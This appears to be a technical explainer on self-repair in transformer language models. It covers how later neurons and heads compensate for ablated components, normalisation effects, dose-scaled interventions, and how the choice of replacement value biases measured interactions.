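The later neuron activates only in the third run, so it contributes 0 − 0 − 1.0 = −1.0 to the interaction. If the neuron lowered the logit instead of raising it, it would contribute +1.0. It doesn't respond to the target specifically in either case, and the canceller's activation never depends on the target.

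Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a general formula for the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it. The same argument works for two neurons in one layer. If A and B are their contributions,

interaction = Aᵀ H B

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit with respect to the stream, averaged over the states between the four runs. H measures curvature, so the interaction is zero if the rest of the model responds linearly over this range. Otherwise, larger contributions tend to produce larger interactions, which is one reason to compare a canceller with neurons that write equally long vectors.

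Measuring probabilities instead of logits adds another nonlinearity. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the first leads by 1.0 logit. If removing the target, the canceller and both changes that lead by −2.0, +1.5 and −0.5, as in the same-layer case, the first token's probability goes from 0.73 to 0.27, 0.92 and 0.62 respectively. The interaction is zero in logits but +0.16 in probability.

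Ordinary dependence between layers also produces interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed whole MLPs from GPT-2 small on prompts about an event that "lasted from the year" 17XX "to the year 17", where the second year should be later. The interaction between the first two MLPs was +0.286, as expected if the second depends on the first one's output. The interaction between the second and third was −0.216. Removing them separately lowered the preference for later years by 0.374 and 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two, so each partly compensated for the loss of the other.

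Two extra measurements help to show whether an interaction comes from the canceller. The first is the canceller's activation in the run without the target. A downstream canceller should become less active, but the activation can't change at that position if the two neurons are in the same layer. The second measurement repeats the four runs with every component except the two neurons held at its value from the unmodified run. This removes the effects of all other components. Holding the final normalisation fixed removes a further effect that can look like repair.

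No standard threshold separates a negligible interaction from an important one. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compared interactions with the errors of an additive model in small transformers. Across 39 ablations, the additive model's predictions were generally worse when interactions were larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). The first 14 ablations suggested a clear cut-off, but it didn't hold for the other 25. It is therefore better to judge an interaction against the results for comparable random neurons than against a fixed number.

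### Controls for removing a canceller

Those random neurons should come from the canceller's layer and match its activation and write-vector length, so that each removal subtracts a vector of the same length from the stream. Each one then takes the canceller's place in the four-run test, where it is removed both alone and together with the target. If many matched neurons raise the logit by 1.5 or have an interaction of −1.5, the candidate's effect isn't unusual.

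*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matched the length of the removed vector in this way for sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions that a separately trained network finds in a model's activations. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead matched the size of the shift in activation. It moved neurons associated with a language towards their average activation on other languages, and moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving the random neurons caused about 1% as much damage, so the size of the shift couldn't explain the effect.

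Comparing the candidate with a few random neurons isn't enough. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that a small number of random sets happen to include neurons critical to the model. The spread of the results keeps growing as the researchers draw more sets, so the standard deviation is a poor basis for comparison. Counting how many random draws match or exceed the candidate's effect works better. With n draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), which is 1/321 for the 320 sets in that study.

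A test of a downstream canceller also needs random components to remove in place of the target. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that become more important after the three writers in GPT-2 small are removed. For comparison, they searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 closest to the writers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time when the real writers were removed, compared with about 40% for the matched groups. The same approach would show whether a canceller's effect depends on this particular target or changes after any equally disruptive removal.

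The final test also needs texts that were not used in the search. Wang's groups kept their opposite effects on five more random samples of 500 prompts. For a pair of neurons, all four runs should use the same texts, and the interaction should be calculated for each text as well as on average, because positive and negative interactions can average to near zero.

The last control is to measure general damage, for example by how much the removal changes next-token probabilities on unrelated text. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies a few "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model fail across many tasks, while removing random neurons or ones with large weights does much less harm. If a supposed canceller were one of these keystone neurons, a change in the chosen logit would be weak evidence about its relationship with the target.

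Gong and colleagues measured this damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities don't change. On unrelated text, it was 0.14 when they removed the writers and the eight heads chosen by their main method, and 0.47 when they instead chose the eight heads by the size of the heads' effect after the writers were removed. A large effect on the task can therefore come with more damage elsewhere, so a canceller's effect should be compared with that of random neurons that do a similar amount of general damage.

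## What later neurons do when a component is removed

The four-run test measures how a removal changes the output, but it doesn't identify which later components changed in response. Several studies have tracked those changes after removing attention heads or whole layers. The neurons in their results responded to these removals and weren't removed themselves, which limits what the results imply about a target neuron.

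### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-studied case was the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small has to choose between two names, as in the prompts about Alice and Bob. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the three heads that copy the right name. To check that they hadn't missed any, they replaced all three heads' outputs with their averages over sentences with other names. The margin for the right name fell by only 5%.

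Wang and colleagues then measured direct effects again and identified the eight heads that now had the largest ones as backup heads. Four of them had closely resembled the original three before the removal, but two had mainly copied the wrong name. When Gong and colleagues repeated the removal on their own prompts, the margin, initially 2.57, fell by 0.28. Removing the backup heads as well reduced the margin by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. In another test, they removed the original three and kept the outputs of the heads selected by their method at their ordinary values. The margin dropped sharply, so those heads preserve the answer by changing their outputs.

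*The Hydra Effect* reported similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout doesn't seem to be necessary for it. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, which could teach a model not to rely on any one part. The study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than its direct effect. Without compensation, the total should be at least as large, since later layers also lose part of their input.

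*The Hydra Effect* compared each later layer's direct effect before and after a layer was removed. In its featured examples, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer raise the leading token's logit more than before, and made late MLPs lower that logit less than they had in the ordinary run. Attention accounted for more of the response when the removed layer was early, and by layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

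That figure combines two different mechanisms, which the study separates with a toy model. Let the output be y = x + f, where x normally equals a signal u = 3. With erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 whether x is 3 or has been set to 0. With a backup, f is 0 while x is intact and becomes 3 when x is removed, so y is always 3. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but the signal reaches the output only with the backup.

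### Copy suppression

The two negative heads in the indirect-object task are a worked-out example of erasure. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. Earlier components often predict that a word from the text will appear again. For example, after "All's fair in love and", they promote "love". The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction. Keeping only this behaviour and averaging out everything else the head did preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

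If an earlier head stops promoting a name, a copy-suppressing head has less to suppress. To find out how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues removed the name-copying heads and measured each later component's direct effect on the margin before (x) and after (y):

component's share of self-repair = (y − x) / sum of (y − x) over all later components

The two negative heads accounted for 39%, and backup heads accounted for much of the rest. When the name-copying heads write a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name-copying heads therefore weakens suppression by the negative heads and strengthens copying by the backup heads, and both changes raise the name's logit.

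The 39% comes from one narrow task in one small model. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in Llama-2 as well, but they were weaker in larger models.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda studied general text instead of narrow tasks, and single heads instead of whole layers. They ran each model on text from the Pile, a large training collection, and replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text. For the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, they did this on up to a million tokens. As before, self-repair is the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. They subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary before calculating these changes, because raising every logit equally doesn't affect the probabilities. The replacement output has almost no direct effect on the correct token's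 logit, so the change in direct effect is close to minus the head's original direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.8 to the correct logit, and replacing its output reduces that contribution to zero. If the logit falls by 1.0, the self-repair is −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage rather than repair, since later components now work worse. If the logit rises by 0.1, the self-repair is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which is more than the head contributed.

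Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed positive self-repair on average, but seldom enough to restore the whole effect. The averages cover only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, because most heads do little on most tokens. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for a single head. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but these showed no clear relationship with how much the logit changed when the head was removed.

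### Anti-erasure neurons

Part of the repair comes from neurons that had been opposing the head's effect and push less in the opposing direction once the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Such a neuron can contribute to self-repair without ever supporting the answer.

Their main example is head 11 in layer 10 of Pythia-160M, just before the last MLP. They took the 2% of tokens on which that MLP repaired the most and found the neuron that repaired the most on each one. This neuron had usually lowered the correct token's logit in the ordinary run, and lowered it less after the head was removed. The MLP as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neuron's opposing effect.

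This result is less striking than it looks because the neurons were selected for having the largest rise in direct effect. Replacing a head's output disturbs the input of every later neuron. A neuron with a direct effect of −0.30 can add 0.30 to the logit by becoming inactive, while a neuron at +0.30 would have to double its activation to add the same amount. The neuron with the largest rise would therefore often be one that had opposed the answer, even if the disturbance were unrelated to what the head wrote. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated change of the same size would show how much of the pattern depends on the head.

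In a second experiment, Rushing and Nanda removed one late head with a large average direct effect in each of four models, then ranked all the neurons in the last MLP by how much they repaired on each token. In Llama-7B, the top neuron repaired 10% of the direct effect of head 8 in layer 30 in over 40% of cases, which is a lot for one neuron in a layer of 11,008. The top neuron can differ from token to token, so the result doesn't show that any single neuron consistently repairs this head.

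Not all of this repair is anti-erasure. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, the highest-ranked neurons typically had negative direct effects in the ordinary run. In Llama-7B, only neurons in the first rank typically did. Neurons in the next ranks probably contributed to the repair by adding support for the answer, as a backup does.

The experiment also doesn't show whether removing the head affects the repairing neurons directly or through other components. In GPT-2 small, the removed head is in layer 9 and the last MLP is in layer 11, so a repairing neuron could be responding to changes in components between them. To claim that a neuron responds directly to the head's output and counteracts it, a researcher would have to change only what that neuron receives from the head.

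### Repair through the final normalisation

Even some attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation could have responded to the removal of these heads.

Let r be the final stream, s its size and u the correct token's row of the unembedding, so that the logit is r · u / s, leaving out constants. Replacing the head's output changes the stream by Δ and its size to s′. If nothing else responds,

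new logit = (r + Δ) · u / s′ = (s / s′) × (logit + change in direct effect)

because the change in direct effect, measured with the original s, is Δ · u / s. Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's equation:

change in logit = (s / s′ − 1) × logit + (s / s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose no neuron responds to the removal, but the stream shrinks so that s / s′ is 1.02. The logit was 15 before the removal, and the head's direct effect changes by −0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit changes by −0.21. The measured self-repair is −0.21 + 0.5 = 0.29, so more than half of the head's effect appears to have been repaired.

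The repair in this case is (s / s′ − 1) × (logit + change in direct effect), or 0.02 × 14.5. It depends mostly on the size of the logit and hardly at all on the head's direct effect. If s / s′ were the same, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.2 would produce a repair of almost 0.30, so the logit would rise by about 0.1 even though the head had supported it.

Normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor (constants aside), so this effect can't change which token has the highest logit. It can still change the difference between two logits. A ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 logits by 0.2, which is large compared with many direct effects.

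#### When the stream shrinks

Setting a head's output h to zero shortens the stream r if r · h is greater than half the squared length of h. This happens when the head writes partly in the direction of the whole stream. For example, if h is a tenth as long as r and the cosine between them is about 0.25, the stream's original length is 1.02 times its length after the head is removed. Heads that strongly promote the correct token are likely to meet this condition, because other components usually promote it too.

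Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. Replacing the head's output with values from unrelated text shrank the residual stream on 91% of these tokens, replacing it with the head's average shrank it on 99%, and replacing it with zero shrank it on all of them. With another last-layer head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had supported that token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

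Removing a cancelled neuron can have the opposite effect. Suppose the target writes A, a canceller in the same layer has an offset share of o, and the rest of the stream is at right angles to A. Removing the target then changes the squared length of the stream by (2o − 1) × (A · A). If the canceller offsets less than half of A, the stream gets shorter and normalisation restores part of any positive logit. If it offsets more than half, the stream gets longer and the logit shrinks. A single neuron usually changes s much less than a head does, but neuron 945 in GPT-2 Medium, which acts mainly through s, is an exception.

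#### How much repair comes from normalisation

To estimate how much self-repair comes from normalisation, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs and subtracted this sum from the total self-repair. They divided the remainder by the removed head's original direct effect on each token. Across many layers, the average was around 30%.

The 30% figure is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper's summary and discussion describe it roughly as a share of the self-repair. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and removing it triggers a total repair of 0.30, of which normalisation contributes 0.15. Normalisation then restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the repair.

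The average also depends on how Rushing and Nanda treated extreme values. Direct effects near zero can produce enormous ratios, so they set negative percentages to 0 and percentages above 100 to 100. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation restores 30% of the effect on every token, or that it restores more than the whole effect on three tokens in ten and nothing on the others. Rushing and Nanda point out this ambiguity and treat the figure as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

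Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained much less of the change in the effects of components that respond to their truth neurons, at most 4.5%. The two results don't conflict. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but changes a component's effect of −2.0 by only −0.04. It also can't turn opposition into support, and many of the components in that study switched in this way. Their intervention gave the truth neurons values from the opposite statement, which needn't shorten the stream.

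Normalisation doesn't explain the backup heads either. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backup heads stood out more clearly from other heads. Removing a target neuron twice, once with s free to change and once with s fixed at its original value, separates the effect of normalisation from the response of later neurons.

### Many small changes that cancel

Normalisation accounts for part of a layer's self-repair. The percentage of the rest that the top few neurons explain is unstable, because self-repair is a net total, with some neurons' direct effects rising after the removal and others falling.

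Suppose the rises in one layer add up to 1.00 and the falls to 0.90, so the layer's self-repair is 0.10. If the five largest rises add up to 0.30, the top five neurons explain 300% of it. If the rises were the same on a similar text but the falls added up to 0.80, the same five neurons would explain 150%. If the falls added up to 1.00, there would be no net repair to explain, even though the five neurons had risen by the same amounts.

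Rushing and Nanda estimate that around 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely change when they remove an attention head. The other 40% change slightly, in both directions, and their combined change is not negligible. When Llama-7B's neurons were ranked by how much they repaired, the 7,000 from rank 2,000 to rank 9,000 accounted for less than 15% of the total absolute change. The rest came from the two ends of the ranking, where the effects rose or fell the most. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons accounted for about half of the total.

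The changes in a few top neurons often added up to most of the layer's net repair. Rushing and Nanda considered summarizing this as a single statistic but decided against it, because small changes in the set-up could quickly alter the result. It is safer to report the total rise, the total fall and the net change in logits, and to express a single neuron's change as a fraction of the removed component's direct effect, which, unlike the net change, doesn't approach zero when the layer's rises and falls balance.

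### What varying repairers mean for a fixed pair

The neurons that repair a head also change from one text to another. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens on which head 11 in layer 10 of Pythia-160M was repaired best, and for each token listed the ten last-layer neurons that repaired the head most. No neuron was listed for more than 16% of those tokens. However, Rushing and Nanda noticed that the same neurons often recurred within a single prompt.

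So no single neuron in the last layer is important for cancelling this head on most tokens. But the most frequent repairer was among the top ten on 16% of tokens, about fifty times the 0.3% expected if all 3,072 neurons were equally likely to be there. This suggests that there are neurons that each oppose the head in certain contexts. Rushing and Nanda suspect a link with suppression neurons.

The 16% comes from removing an attention head, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often a neuron's canceller would recur. A head writes in different directions on different tokens, since its output depends on which earlier words it attends to. If it promotes a year in one text and a surname in another, different suppression neurons would oppose it in each. An MLP neuron always writes along the same line, so the neurons that compensate for its removal could well vary less from text to text.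 Nobody has yet run the same experiment with single neurons removed.

Rushing and Nanda discuss an "iterative inference" hypothesis that gives another, more general reason to expect the repairers to vary. Under this hypothesis, each layer reduces the remaining error in a provisional answer. Many components could then do the same job, and a later one would do it only if earlier ones had not. In support, they note that the backup heads copy names on some ordinary text even when nothing has been removed, and that they start copying names when they receive the input of the original name-copying heads. Some heads also write less towards the correct token when their own output is added to their input. However, heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to be repaired, and some circuits need several specialised heads in a fixed order. If the hypothesis holds for neurons, a repairer would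 respond to the state of the answer, whichever component had produced it.

The average repair can therefore be misleading for a proposed pair. A canceller that restores 0.30 logits on 16% of tokens and nothing elsewhere has an average repair of about 0.05 logits, which would look negligible even though the canceller could mask most of the target's effect on those tokens. Grouping tokens by what the target's output promotes, and by whether the canceller was active before the removal, would show on which tokens the pair exists. On the other tokens, different neurons may offset the target, or none may.

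## Varying the target's strength instead of deleting it

Deleting a target neuron gives two measurements of each later component, one with the target and one without it. A backup that activates only when the target is deleted can produce the same two values as a neuron that always opposes the target in proportion to the target's strength. Measuring the later components at intermediate target strengths can distinguish the two. Ahmad and colleagues set their truth neurons to a range of strengths and measured how later components responded, which is the most direct test so far of whether later neurons offset a specific neuron.

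### Paired true and false statements

Ahmad and colleagues built their true/false statements from a public collection of about 1,200 facts. They paired each fact with a false statement by swapping in another attribute of the same type, so one statement might put the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the other in Rome. They then dropped the pairs that a model misjudged, which left between 478 pairs (Qwen2.5 7B) and 598 (Mistral 7B). They measured the margin for the correct verdict only at the position where the answer begins.

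Replacing the activations of the one or two target neurons in each model with their activations from the partner statement lowered the margin by 52.7% in Llama 3 8B, 53.9% in Gemma 2 9B, 54.9% in Qwen and 56.6% in Mistral. This swap removes the correct signal and inserts the opposite one. If the margin changes in proportion to the signal, removing the correct signal alone would lower it by about half as much, or 26% to 28%. Even after the full swap, the models still favoured the correct verdict on average.

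### A scale for the target's signal

Let a be the target's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′) / 2. Any replacement value v then has a position on a scale that Ahmad and colleagues call the dose:

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of +1 leaves the target at its ordinary value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its values on the true and false statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. A dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the other statement in the pair.

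Suppose the target's activation is 4 on the true statement and −2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 1. A dose of +½ sets the target to 2.5 on the true statement. Zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of (0 − 1) / (4 − 1) = −1/3, so it goes past the midpoint and inserts a third of the opposite signal. On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of (0 − 1) / (−2 − 1) = +1/3, which leaves a third of the correct signal.

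The study used doses of +1, +½, 0, −½, −1, −3, −5 and −7. In this example, a dose of −7 would set the target to −20 on the true statement, far from either of its natural values. The scale also stops being useful when the target's activation barely differs between the two statements. With activations of 4 and 3.8, zero ablation would correspond to a dose of −39.

### Measuring a later neuron in the altered model

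To find a later neuron's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues nested one intervention inside another:

1. Run the true statement with the target at the chosen dose, and record the margin.
2. Run the false partner with its target at the same dose on its own scale, and record the later neuron's activation.
3. Repeat the first run, but give the later neuron the activation from step 2. Its contribution is the amount by which the margin falls.

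They then swapped the two statements and repeated the procedure. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. The comparison gives a total effect, and the target's own effect on the margin drops out because the target has the same dose in steps 1 and 3.

Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

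The own term is the later neuron's contribution at dose 0, where the target has the same activation on both statements. It reflects information about the verdict that reaches the later neuron without passing through the target. The slope γ is how much the contribution changes with the target's signal, and it is negative for a counterweight and positive for a relay.

For example, a counterweight with an own term of 0.8 and a slope of −1.2 would contribute −0.4 in the ordinary run and 0.8 at the midpoint. On the true statement, zero ablation of the earlier target has a dose of −1/3, so the line gives a contribution of 1.2. This is a rise of 1.6 from the ordinary run instead of 1.2, so zero ablation overstates the response to neutral removal by a third. On the false statement, the line gives 0.4, and zero ablation understates the response by a third. The contribution under zero ablation averages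 0.8 over the two statements, the same as at the midpoint.

The value of 1.2 assumes that the partner's run receives the mirrored value, 2 in this example. Actual zero ablation sets the target to 0 on both statements, and the nested measurement would give 0.8 for each. The overshoot would still appear in the counterweight's activation, which would move a third further on the true statement than under neutral removal. Ahmad and colleagues note that, in a linear model, a replacement value that ignores which statement is true can remove a neuron's response to the target's signal but can't reverse it.

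### How the later neurons responded

Of the 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and these make up the earlier count of 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Forty-nine of the 68 are MLP neurons (35 counterweights and 14 relays). The balance varies between models, from 18 counterweights and no relays in Llama to 11 counterweights and 8 relays in Mistral. Of the other 13 components, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

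Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them on doses of +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new results with an R² of 0.91 in Llama, 0.90 in Qwen, 0.80 in Gemma and 0.65 in Mistral. An R² of 1 would be perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the averages. The fit needs separate own terms for true and false statements. With one own term for both, the R² for Mistral fell to −0.41.

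A curve through the same three points predicted the new doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the response isn't exactly linear. But the curvature is slight, and allowing for it typically changed a slope by 0.6% to 2.5%. The test doses also lie between the fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth but not that a line describes it best.

The table shows the featured counterweight in each model. Contributions are summed over the true and false statements, and those at dose 0 come from the fitted lines.

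| Model | Counterweight (layer.neuron) | Dose +1 | Dose 0 | Dose −1 | Dose −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.8972 | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.7088 | −2.1 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.13033 | −5.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.8773 | −1.5 | −0.8 | +0.07 | +3.2 |

The Gemma neuron's contribution changes from −2.1 to +3.9, but the +3.9 comes from a dose of −7, and at the midpoint the neuron still opposes the verdict. (The line is a rough guide there, and the dose at which the measured contribution changes sign implies a value nearer −0.8.) All four neurons oppose the verdict less when the target's signal disappears, and they start to support it only after the researcher inserts the opposite signal.

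The same is true of many other components. The study located a change of sign for 53 components, and for 32 of them the fitted line crosses zero beyond a dose of −1, where the target is more extreme than on the partner statement. The straight line usually stops fitting beyond −1 because the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 components stayed on their lines there.

### Responding to the target without opposing the answer

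The slope doesn't determine whether a component opposes the verdict in the ordinary run. That depends on the sum of the own term and the slope, since the dose is +1. These examples use averages per statement, so the Qwen neuron's values are about half the size of those in the previous table:

| Neuron | Own | Slope | Ordinary run (fitted) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27.13033 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | counterweight that opposes the verdict |
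| Mistral 31.13669 | −1.85 | −0.21 | −2.06 | counterweight that opposes the verdict |
| Mistral 29.8705 | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.20 | counterweight that supports the verdict |
| Mistral 24.1021 | −0.013 | +0.007 | −0.006 | relay that opposes the verdict |
| Qwen 24.8308 | +0.17 | +0.09 | +0.26 | relay that supports the verdict |

Mistral's neuron 13669 opposes the verdict more strongly than any other component listed for that model. It can be called a canceller of the target in the ordinary run, since its effect on the verdict opposes the target's. But only about 10% of its opposition depends on the targets' signal, so the target is not the main reason it opposes the verdict. It is also the only component with a sizeable effect whose line was useless at the half doses.

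Ahmad and colleagues could calculate this share for 47 components, and the median was 39%. More than half of a typical component's contribution would therefore remain without the target's signal. This is the earlier distinction between what a candidate offsets anyway and what it offsets in response to the target, now measured on the verdict.

A negative slope doesn't show that the later neuron reads the target directly, because any component between them is free to change with the dose and could pass the signal on.

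### How far the weights predict the response

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether they could identify the strongest responses from the weights alone. They calculated the absolute cosine between the target's write vector and each component's read weights, and compared it with those of 2,000 randomly drawn readers in the same layer. Components that aligned more strongly with the target tended to have steeper slopes, whether negative or positive. The rank correlation was 0.56 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen.

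This makes the cosine useful for deciding which neurons to test first, but it doesn't replace the test. It ranks the slopes but doesn't give their sizes, and it can't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also leaves out two things that affect a slope, the later neuron's gate and how strongly that neuron's output affects the verdict. In Llama, neuron 4049 in layer 21 had one of the three largest slopes, although its alignment was only half a standard deviation above that of random neurons.

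The cosine can also be high when no response is possible. Neuron 4538 in layer 22 of Qwen aligns with a target 14 standard deviations more strongly than random neurons do, but it is in the same layer as the first target and in an earlier layer than the second, so it can't receive input from either.

Across the 81 components, alignment correlated about as well with the contribution in the ordinary run as with the slope. The two are hard to separate because the ordinary contribution includes the slope. Refitting the slopes from doses 0 and −1 alone left correlations between 0.43 and 0.83. All the components had words about truth or falsity among the tokens they most affected, so the correlations could differ for ordinary neurons.

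### Is compensation already there before the deletion?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is a standing response, meaning that later components already react to the target in the ordinary run, and deleting the target reveals this reaction rather than triggering a new one. The gradual change between +1 and −1 supports this for the components they tested. Most of the featured components responded the same way in the base versions of the four models, before instruction tuning. In Gemma, neuron 7088 went from −1.0 to +3.8 in the base model and from −2.2 to +4.0 in the tuned one, on the same pairs.

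Normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the featured neurons' responses, and at most 0.6% at a dose of −1. Neither limit applies to deletion.

#### The same test on GPT-2 small

The indirect-object task lets us check the method on components that other researchers chose. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of two of the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of prompts with the names exchanged. Of the known circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven responded reliably and nearly linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppressing head 7 in layer 10 had a slope of −0.89, and the next steepest slope was −0.13. Five of the seven were backup heads.

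At first, the contribution of head 10 in layer 11 didn't fit a line, because it fell and then rose as the dose changed. When the researchers changed head 7 along with the two name-copying heads, head 10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. Head 10 had been reacting to the name-copying heads largely through head 7. A component can therefore look erratic because another component between it and the target is also responding.

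Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a compatible pattern using ordinary ablations. Head 2 in layer 11, which has the second-largest slope, lowered the margin for the right name by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 after they removed the name-copying heads. Head 2 in layer 10, which has the third-largest slope, raised the margin both times, by 0.05 and then by 0.31. Its negative slope means it supports the answer less when the name-copying heads are active, not that it opposes the answer. The effects of heads 1 and 10 in layer 10, whose slopes are close to zero, barely changed.

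#### What could still switch on

These results suggest that a standing response is a good explanation for the components studied, but they are weak evidence about self-repair in general. The neuron evidence comes from one task and one answer position, and a search limited to components with truth-related vocabulary could miss backups that act through other components.

Averaging could also hide a backup that switches on abruptly. Each point on a line combines hundreds of pairs, so if the backup switched on at a different dose in each pair, the average could still change smoothly. Curves for individual pairs would show whether this happens. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out a component that is unresponsive to the target's signal in the ordinary run and becomes active only after an ablation.

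The slopes also don't show that a counterweight is specific to one target. Gemma has two target neurons and twelve components that oppose the verdict in the ordinary run. At a dose of −7, the average contribution of these twelve rose by 0.89 when the researchers changed both targets, by 0.69 when they changed only neuron 4294 in layer 33, and by 0.60 when they changed only neuron 2046 in layer 28. The components seem to respond to a signal about truth that both neurons help to carry. The matched-neuron control would show how much of the response is specific.

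### Choosing a replacement value

Every ablation puts something in the target's place, and the choice affects both the target's measured importance and the apparent response of its cancellers. On the dose scale, the common choices compare as follows:

| Replacement | Value given to the target | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | depends on how far the midpoint is from zero |
| Mean | average over a reference set | 0 on average if the set is balanced |
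| Resample, similar prompts | value on a randomly chosen prompt | near +1 or −1, depending on the draw |
| Partner | value on the paired prompt | −1 |
| Midpoint | average of the two paired values | 0 |
| Optimal | constant that least changes the predictions | depends on the model and task |

#### Zero and mean

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since a component's neutral state needn't be zero. Setting a component to zero removes both its average output and the part that varies between inputs. Mean ablation removes only the variation and keeps the average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sets out. This makes the mean a closer fit for testing what information about the current text a neuron passes to later layers. Zero suits a test of what would happen if the neuron wrote nothing. For a neuron that is nearly inactive on the reference texts, the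 two values will be almost the same.

The mean depends on the reference set. If all the reference statements were true, mean ablation would leave the target near its usual value on true statements and near the opposite value on false ones. Even with a balanced set, mean ablation is neutral only on average. For the two name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, the median dose of mean ablation was close to 0, but the dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for one head and 40% for the other. Among the truth neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found individual doses as large as 5.1.

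#### Resampling and optimal constants

Resample ablation uses values that the target actually takes, but on a true/false task the effect of each draw depends on the donor statement's verdict. A donor with the same verdict changes almost nothing, while one with the opposite verdict inserts the wrong signal. Averaging over many draws gives a dose near 0, but the results of single draws vary widely. If the donor is unrelated text on which the target is usually inactive, resampling is much like zero ablation with added noise.

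Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish damage from deletion, which removes information the model was using, from damage from spoofing, which inserts information that misleads it. In the worked example, zero ablation deletes the target's signal on the true statement and inserts a third of the opposite signal. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least across the task. No other input-independent replacement does less damage on average.

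On the indirect-object task, replacing a component (an attention head or a whole MLP block) with its optimal constant did, for the median component, 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So for most components, the replacement value caused more of the damage measured by those three methods than the loss of information did. The differences would probably be smaller for single neurons, but nobody seems to have made this comparison for them.

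The optimal constant has two drawbacks for studying cancellers. It is chosen to minimise any departure from the original predictions, so even an improvement in the answer counts as damage, and the signed change in the logit still needs a separate measurement. The best constant may also change once the canceller is gone, so searching for a new one in each run of the four-run test would mix that change into the interaction.

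#### Keeping comparisons fair

The dose affects the interaction directly. If removing the canceller means giving it its value from the partner's run, the straight-line law implies

interaction = γ × (1 − dose)

With a slope of −1.2, the interaction is −1.2 at the midpoint, −1.6 at a dose of −1/3 and −2.4 at −1. The replacement value alone can therefore make the same two neurons appear to interact twice as strongly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly found that a head's interaction with the rest of GPT-2 small grew roughly in proportion to how far they moved the head's output from its ordinary value towards its value on another prompt. Interactions measured with different replacement values can't be compared without adjusting for this.

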